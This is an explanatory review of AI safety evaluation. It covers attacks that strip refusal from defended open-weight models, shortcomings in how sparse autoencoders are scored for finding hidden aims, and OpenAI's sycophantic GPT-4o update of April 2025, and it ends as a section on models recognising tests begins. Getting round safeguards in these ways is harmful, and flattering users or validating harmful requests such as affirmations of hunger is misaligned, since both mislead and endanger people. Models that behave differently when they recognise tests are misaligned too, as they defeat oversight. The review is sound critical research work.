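All of these defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning and little compute. One removes an internal direction associated with refusal, and the other writes the start of the model's answer. They tried both on TAR's refusal version and on SEAM, a 2025 defence that tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after the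 refusal direction was removed, which was the stronger attack on this model.

| Benchmark | No defence, edited | SEAM, before | SEAM, edited | TAR, before | TAR, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 85 | 2 | 73 | 5 | 26 |
| AdvBench | 97 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 62 |
| HarmBench | 97 | 1 | 93 | 29 | 33 |

The success rates count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked on it, which favors the attacker. But ten variants, chosen in advance on separate requests, still achieved on average 85 percent of the full rate.

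SEAM clearly failed, but how well TAR held is uncertain. The same paper reports 77 percent for TAR on HarmBench from what should be the same search, and 83 percent on BeaverTails in a separate experiment. TAR's resistance also came with a drop in MMLU accuracy from 68.0 to 47.4 percent. Kuo and colleagues propose a defence that simulates the edit during training. Combined with TAR, it lowered the success rate of the edit to 67 percent and that of fine-tuning to 43 percent, but they do not consider the gap closed.

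These results show that the protection claimed for TAR was narrower than what a developer needs before releasing weights. They do not strictly refute TAR, whose designers had said they considered only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a separate study of three open-weight models, likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

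### An attacker who keeps going

Designers usually test a defence by running an attack for a fixed number of training steps or examples and reporting the harm. Real attackers decide how much to train after the weights are public, and can continue if the model still refuses. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a check that Carlini and colleagues recommended for image classifiers in 2019, which is to double the length of an attack and see whether it succeeds more often.

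Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and sorted them into two strategies. Anchoring tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while self-destruction lets it learn but makes its general abilities collapse. They argue that the designers in both cases prepare for a limited attacker. Some defences, for instance, protect the model against changes up to a certain size, and others against a short simulated attack, such as TAR's 64 steps. With enough training, the model moves beyond the conditions the defence was built for.

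To test this, they applied six of the defences to four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every attack made three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples. The researchers measured harm and general ability at 21 points along the way. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

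The count of 72 out of 72 overstates the defences' failure, because even a tiny increase in harm is enough for a run to be included. The 72 include runs on Zephyr-7B in which a defence called VAA kept harm low at every measurement. In several other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which is the intended effect of a self-destruction defence. One of the six defences had been designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to harmful requests. The average increase in harm and the comparison with undefended models are better evidence that most of these defences delay an attacker without stopping one.

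Testing a safeguard against a fixed attack budget is reasonable if the budget is stated. Qi and colleagues compare such tests with the ratings for household safes, one of which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can use that rating because it states the time and the tools. The equivalent for a model would be a curve showing how its harm and ability change as the attacker uses more resources. *TamperTest*, a 2026 testing framework, goes some way toward this by monitoring the model throughout fine-tuning and combining the results into one score.

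According to the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in one well-known test of a small model probably cost about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how that cost grows with model size, so results on models with 8 billion parameters give little indication of what it would cost to attack one with hundreds of billions.

Newer defences directly target long fine-tuning attacks. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* presents CLAMP, which tries to make each harmful update smaller than the last. If every update were at most 90 percent as large as the one before, even endless training could move the weights no further than ten times the size of the first update. The paper claims a bound that holds beyond the number of steps it simulates. But it describes the shrinking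 as "local", and an attacker who changes the training method may be able to leave the region where it applies.

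## Sparse autoencoders and their quality scores, 2023 to 2026

Testers can check a safeguard by attacking the model and reading what it writes, but this doesn't work well for a model with a hidden aim, which might behave perfectly in every test and pursue the aim only later. Interpretability researchers look for such aims inside the model, in the numbers it computes as it processes text. A tool that listed every concept a model represents would let a reviewer search the list for deception or unintended goals. Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, called this plan "enumerative safety" in a 2025 forum discussion. He wrote that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about sparse autoencoders because they seemed to be a step towards it.

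A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's activations into many features, ideally ones that people can understand. The safety property is that these features match the concepts the model uses and leave little out. The safety metrics measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations and how understandable its features look. These scores were high in 2024, but in early 2025 much simpler methods beat the autoencoders on practical tasks. In 2026, autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

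### How the tool works and how researchers score it

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction among the activations and using only a few concepts at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. If x is the list of activations at one layer for one token, it computes

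encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

and training makes this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The entries of z are the features, and there are often 32 times as many features as activations. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. The squared error penalizes differences between x̂ and x. The other term adds up the sizes of all the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers hope that an autoencoder that must rebuild x from a few features will learn the concepts the model uses.

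Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Four are common:

- Explained variance is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of x. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average.
- Automated interpretability uses two language models. One reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common, and the other uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The score is often the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 0.5.
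- Sparse probing takes the one or few features that differ most between texts with and without some concept, and trains a simple classifier on them.
- Causal editing changes features and checks the model's answers. If a researcher replaces the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" in the right places, the model should put Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

### The founding claims

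Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their autoencoder results on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had posted similar ones. Both groups worked on small models and found features with clear meanings, such as Arabic text or DNA sequences. In May 2024 Anthropic reported that the method also worked on its own Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. Its researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which produced a chatbot that kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

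In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (June 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues described an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. They also warned that copying the activations more accurately was not the goal, because an infinitely large autoencoder could give every possible activation its own feature and copy them all perfectly while revealing nothing about the model.

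Their results also depended heavily on the choice of score. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's copies, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 percent of the computation used to train GPT-4. An older score compares the drop in performance with the drop caused by setting all the activations to zero, which ruins the model. On that score, the same autoencoder reached 98.2 percent.

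Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, list eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. They note that earlier work had mostly relied on proxies such as reconstruction error, and they knew of only two papers reporting that autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task. In one, autoencoder features separated geographic facts less well than ordinary neurons did, and in the other, they were worse than simpler methods at making a model unlearn bioweapons knowledge.

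### Detecting concepts with and without an autoencoder

Kantamneni and colleagues chose a task that researchers already cared about, detecting from a model's activations whether a text has some property. They collected 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. The simpler methods were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained directly on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The autoencoder classifiers used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

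If features are concepts, they should help most when a classifier could easily learn the wrong thing. The researchers therefore also tested small training sets, imbalanced ones, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. For ordinary, small and imbalanced training sets, they measured what a practitioner would gain from having autoencoders available. They picked the classifier that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with autoencoders among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an autoencoder classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and having autoencoders available slightly lowered the average test score. Small and imbalanced training sets showed no meaningful average gain. For wrong labels and shifted test texts, the researchers compared the autoencoder directly with logistic regression and found no advantage.

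One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences that mentioned living rooms almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all.

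Newer designs hardly helped. Across the eight designs, the researchers saw a slight upward trend in detection that was not statistically significant.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a weak comparison could make autoencoders look good. An October 2024 report from Anthropic had found that autoencoder classifiers slightly outperformed simpler ones on one dataset when they used the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 datasets. Against classifiers that read only the last token, the autoencoders' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It dropped to 8.7 percent when the simpler classifiers could also use the whole text. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted the autoencoders to win, described the results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted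 a few months earlier. Throughout the project, promising results had "initially tricked" them, then disappeared when they built a stronger baseline.

### Google DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. Its members had also designed one of the eight versions, described in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team published negative results and announced that they were giving basic autoencoder research a lower priority.

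Their task was to detect harmful intent in a user's message, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples, a mix of harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. They expected a classifier built on a few features to do better on the new examples because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

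A linear probe, a simple classifier trained here on the raw activations, generalized better than the autoencoder's features, with an AUC of 0.999 on the new material. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together fitted them and did well on similar messages, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the gap came from information the autoencoder lost, since a linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new material than one trained on the originals.

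These researchers had good reason to want a different result, which makes their report more convincing than a rival's would be. But it is not fully independent of the 113-task study, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Smith and colleagues said they changed their minds because of several failures together and the difficulty of finding a convincing success, and that the probing results alone would not have been enough. They kept autoencoders as one tool among others, but thought the field had invested too much in them.

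### Steering a model

Autoencoders are also meant to let people change what a model does, as the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had suggested. *AxBench* (January 2025) tested this more broadly, using 500 concepts. As Peng, Movva and colleagues describe the benchmark in *Position* (2025), a model receives an ordinary question for each concept, such as "where should I visit today?", and has to work the concept into its answer. Another language model judges whether the answer is fluent, addresses the question and includes the concept. To steer with an autoencoder, the researchers found the feature that best predicted the concept and increased its value.

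Fine-tuning the model on answers containing the concept steered it better than the autoencoder did, and so did simply asking for the concept in the prompt. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression, also beat the autoencoder at detecting the concepts in texts. The steering result is less surprising, because developers train language models to follow instructions, but it still matters for anyone who wants to use features to control a model.

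*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features linked to refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones. It also systematically lowered the model's scores on other tasks, even with safe inputs.

### A test with a known answer

The downstream tests showed that high scores did not guarantee usefulness, but did not show whether the features were real. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them. They then trained four leading sparse autoencoder designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number to activate.

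In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent.

Almost all the recovered features were common ones. With the frequencies used in this test, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the signal while missing nearly all the rare features. This is a serious weakness for enumerative safety, because a hidden aim that matters only in unusual situations would probably be rare.

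The artificial problem may be harder than the real one in one respect, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions. The autoencoders that the same researchers trained on Gemma-2-2B had 80 to 320 active features for 2,304 dimensions, or about one for every 7 to 29. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the failures. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200, even though its explained variance was about 0.67, which researchers would normally consider fairly good.

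### Random baselines

Another way to check a score is to apply it to something that cannot have the property the score is supposed to measure. Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this kind of check in 2018 on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps looked sensible to people but could not have shown what the classifier had learned. Their paper came out five years before the first claims about sparse autoencoders for language models.

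In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a similar test to sparse autoencoders and reported that the autoencoders found understandable features even in language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so understandable features are weak evidence of what a model has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same to the encoder's weights, which determine what activates each feature. A milder version started the decoder at random directions and let each one move only while its cosine with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. They then trained the rest of each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The table compares the headline results for these baselines and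 for fully trained autoencoders.

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures make the baselines look more random than they were, because at least the numbers for explained variance and causal editing come from the mild version. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction that started at right angles to it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could align the mild version's directions with others far more closely than chance would.

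The stricter versions did worse on most scores, with explained variance of about 0.6 and causal editing scores between 0.57 and 0.63. With the random encoder, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The difference was less clear on sparse probing, where in one comparison an autoencoder with entirely random decoder directions matched the fully trained one at 0.70, and the random encoder reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

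### Which scores track the truth

To compare autoencoders, researchers usually use SAEBench, a suite of tests that Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in December 2024. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin audited six of its scores. He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, in which related features tended to occur together, and added a perfect autoencoder built from the true features. He then checked whether autoencoders with higher scores recovered the true features better.

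Two scores failed badly. Spurious correlation removal, which is supposed to measure whether deleting features can remove a bias from a classifier, ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting features damages only the intended classifier, had almost no correlation with recovery (-0.03) at its usual setting. When Chanin applied both to autoencoders for a real model, the scores sometimes got worse as training went on. He advises researchers to stop using either score.

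Sparse probing did better. Its rank correlation with recovery ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the autoencoder could be expected to contain. But it did not distinguish good autoencoders from better ones. On single features, when the classifier could use 16 autoencoder features, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, although the autoencoders' match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues was the most reliable score in the audit.

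Chanin also scored the same autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds. On the standard sparse probing score with one feature, two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be distinguishable from seed noise. Korznikov and colleagues reported a gap of 0.03 between trained and partly random autoencoders, so a researcher comparing one run of each could not reliably have told them apart.

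The ground-truth test could not cover automated interpretability or causal editing, which need real text or a real language model, so neither metric has been checked against known features. Fully trained autoencoders barely beat the best random baselines on one of these metrics and did not beat them on the other.

### The defenders' replies

Marks objected that the probing experiments did not test the main claims about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary ones, because that depends on whether the property can be built from a few concepts. He is probably right, and Smith and colleagues admitted they had become less sure whether even an ideal autoencoder should outperform ordinary classifiers. But the objection doesn't explain the information missing from the autoencoder's copies or the rare features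 missing in the artificial test. Marks also thought people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of concepts probably had "a big update to make".

Peng and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody had thought of. In the tests that autoencoders lost, such as detecting a basketball player's name, the researcher already knew which concept to look for. As examples of discovery, Peng and colleagues cite work that used features to find what predicts clicks on news headlines, and work that traced the concepts a model uses when it does addition or completes a poem. Rajiv Movva, one of the paper's two lead authors, also led the headline study.

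The critics' own experiments support this defence in part. A feature for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have separated the two groups by punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences and judged a quarter of the labels to be wrong. On those sentences, the single feature was clearly more accurate than logistic regression.

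However, simpler methods could often make the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues also found the incorrect grammar labels by looking at the sentences where logistic regression disagreed with the labels. Marks acknowledged a similar result from an exercise in which people tried to uncover an aim that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Autoencoders had helped, but searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

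Discovering features is also a less ambitious goal than enumerative safety, because a researcher can find a suspicious feature and check it by other means without having a complete list of features. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden aim, particularly if autoencoders miss most rare features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They report that autoencoders come close to the benchmark's fine-tuning result when a supervised procedure chooses and labels the features. This suggests that *AxBench* used the wrong features for some concepts. But the procedure needs examples of the concept, and anyone who has those can also fine-tune the model.

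### How long the tests took

Counted from Anthropic's paper of 4 October 2023, the main tests arrived as follows.

| Test | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features against plain neurons on geographic facts | September 2024 | 11 months |
| *AxBench*, steering and detection on 500 concepts | January 2025 | nearly 16 months |
| Autoencoders applied to models with random weights | January 2025 | nearly 16 months |
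| Detection on 113 tasks | February 2025 | 16 to 17 months |
| Partly random autoencoders | February 2026 | 28 months |

The downstream tests do not strictly refute the 2023 paper, which claimed to find understandable features, not to beat logistic regression. The tests with random components bear more directly on the original evidence because they show that an autoencoder can score well without having learned its feature directions. The delay in discovering the weakness of reconstruction error alone was even shorter, because Gao and colleagues disclosed it in the June 2024 paper that reported their 16 million features.

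Anthropic's report of October 2024 claimed that sparse autoencoders had an advantage over simpler classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues published contrary evidence four months later, but it does not fully refute the claim, because they did not have Anthropic's dataset and allowed that it might be one of the few on which autoencoders perform better.

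## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

The misleading scores for sparse autoencoders mattered mostly to interpretability researchers. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on misleading scores to launch an update to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, who exposed the gap within days.

The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The safety property at stake was that the model answers honestly even when the truth is unwelcome. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI based its launch decision on metrics that measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down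 ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how often people came back.

### What changed in training

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning in the last stage of training a ChatGPT model. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

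The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of 20 percent, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever the weight is above one third, even though neither answer has changed.

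OpenAI's explanation shifted slightly within a few days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May attributed it to the combination of changes and called this an "early assessment". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to excessive weight on conversations that users had liked. The accounts agree that user feedback played a large part. None of them describes an experiment that retrained the model with one change removed at a time, so the size of each change's contribution is unknown.

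### The tests the update passed

OpenAI checked each candidate in four ways. Offline evaluations used fixed question sets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, as well as the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old one.

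The offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those of behaviour. One candidate, which employees called HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because training had favoured answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-up ratings. Those ratings would improve whether the answers had become more useful or only more flattering. Telling the two apart would have required a standard other than the user's approval.

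OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related subjects, such as how models mirror users and how users rely on them emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the pre-release checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

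### The testers' warning

The vibe checks caught some of the problem, but accounts differ on how much. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off and that some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

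If the newspaper's version is right, the testers had identified the failure that the metrics missed. Several employees, some of them anonymous, support the newspaper's version, and OpenAI had a reason to describe the warning as vague. OpenAI also conceded that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Both versions could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing.

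OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and good metrics, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. That is a fair criticism of this launch, but whether testers' impressions should usually prevail depends on how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives that count.

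### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins to roll out the update |
| 25 April | The rollout is complete, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces that it "improved both intelligence and personality" |
| 26 to 27 April | Users complain publicly; by Sunday the 27th OpenAI sees that the model is not behaving as expected, and that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation |
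| 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation |

Many complaints came with examples that anyone could judge. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a more worrying example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reproduces a 27 April post that called GPT-4o the most misaligned model anyone had released.

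The delay was therefore about two days from Altman's announcement. This figure is less exact than those for the other cases because OpenAI had not published a sycophancy score or specifically claimed that the model was free of flattery. The closest it came to such a claim was Altman's remark about personality and the standard in the Model Spec.

Scale helps explain why the public noticed a problem that the A/B test had not revealed. If one user in 100,000 was annoyed enough to complain publicly, a test group of 100,000 would have contained about one such person, while the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week would have included 5,000. A/B test results are also averages, so mild approval from a majority can hide strong dislike from a minority. And a user may find a flattering answer pleasant until other people post theirs and show that the model flatters them too.

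OpenAI could also withdraw the update quickly because it runs the model on its own servers.

### What users did not see

The rollback restored a version from late March, known inside the company as GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI thus publicly acknowledged the March version's milder sycophancy about a month after release, but the rollback left it in place.

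More serious effects took longer to emerge. In March Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. By November the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot measure the harm done by the April update, which was in full use for only about three days, and a crisis during a conversation does not show that the chatbot caused it.

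The episode illustrates which failures users are good at finding. Anyone can recognise absurd praise for a bad business idea and post a screenshot. Someone whose false belief the chatbot keeps confirming may be delighted, has no reason to complain, and is usually the only person who sees the conversation. That person would give the chatbot a thumbs-up and come back every day, so approval metrics would count the worst outcomes as successes.

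GPT-4o also remained in use for many months after the scandal. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but many users said the new model felt cold. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, reports that Altman first brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and in October promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch* report on the withdrawal notes that it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model. OpenAI said 0.1 percent of its customers were still using GPT-4o, which would be about 800,000 people a week.

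### Measuring sycophancy

The simplest test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same question twice while claiming opposite opinions. A journalist tried this for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. When she said that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT agreed with "part of that". When she said in a new conversation that it had made them lonelier, ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes". Both answers added qualifications, and five informal prompts prove little. A large set of such pairs would give a score that does not depend on whether the user enjoyed the answer.

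Sycophancy can also appear only after the user pushes back several times, which a single-question test would miss. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) came out the month after the rollback. *PARROT* (2025) followed in November with a benchmark for whether models keep true answers under persuasion, and *SPINE* (2026) focuses on sustained pressure over many turns. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) treats yielding as varying with the task, the model and the kind of pressure, which makes a single score hard to interpret.

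A sycophancy score can create a new gap between metric and property. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that a model should still change its mind when the user is right. Suppose a tester objects to 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from each of two models. The first model never changes an answer. The second abandons 10 of its correct answers but fixes 80 of its incorrect ones. A metric that counts only abandoned correct answers would rate the first model better, even though it ends with 100 correct answers out of 200 and the second ends with 170.

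Outside tests of OpenAI's later models have mostly examined how a chatbot treats people in distress, a related and more serious question. In October 2025 the non-profit group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. In October 2026 Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described two further studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage dependence. These groups all reported improvement since GPT-4o, but their findings are weaker evidence about everyday flattery.

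### Did OpenAI's process improve?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised sycophancy tests before release, more weight on hands-on testing, a trial phase for volunteers and fuller release notes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the developer's own tests of the model, is the clearest evidence that the company kept part of this promise. It was published 101 days after the rollback began. On a fixed set of messages designed to resemble real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length scored 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, the standard version gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o,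 by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

These scores come from OpenAI, which had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same automated judge, or a similar one, produced both the reward and the final measurements, the model could have learned to avoid the flattery that the judge detects while keeping subtler kinds. TechRadar reports that some ChatGPT users suspect this has happened. The A/B figures are better evidence than the fixed set because real users chose the prompts, but they would also omit any flattery that the judge fails to detect.

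OpenAI also checked for sycophancy when it made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that the model was too formal. It announced that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to a statement that a user quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The announcement gave no numbers. The check was needed because training models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic, according to a 2025 paper cited in *SPINE*.

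In October 2025 OpenAI added new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance. Later system cards, including the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), report tests on these subjects in which a simulated user holds a long conversation and adapts to the model's replies, which fixed messages cannot do. But the metric is the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, and a reply can comply while praising a hopeless business plan.

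The promise to let testers stop a launch is harder to check, since it matters only when the testers' judgement conflicts with the metrics again. The commercial pressure behind the April decision has continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

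## Anti-scheming training and models that recognise tests, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI missed the flattery in its April 2025 update partly because it had no test for it. In September 2025 it announced a safety result based on many tests, along with evidence that the models may have done well partly because they recognised the tests.

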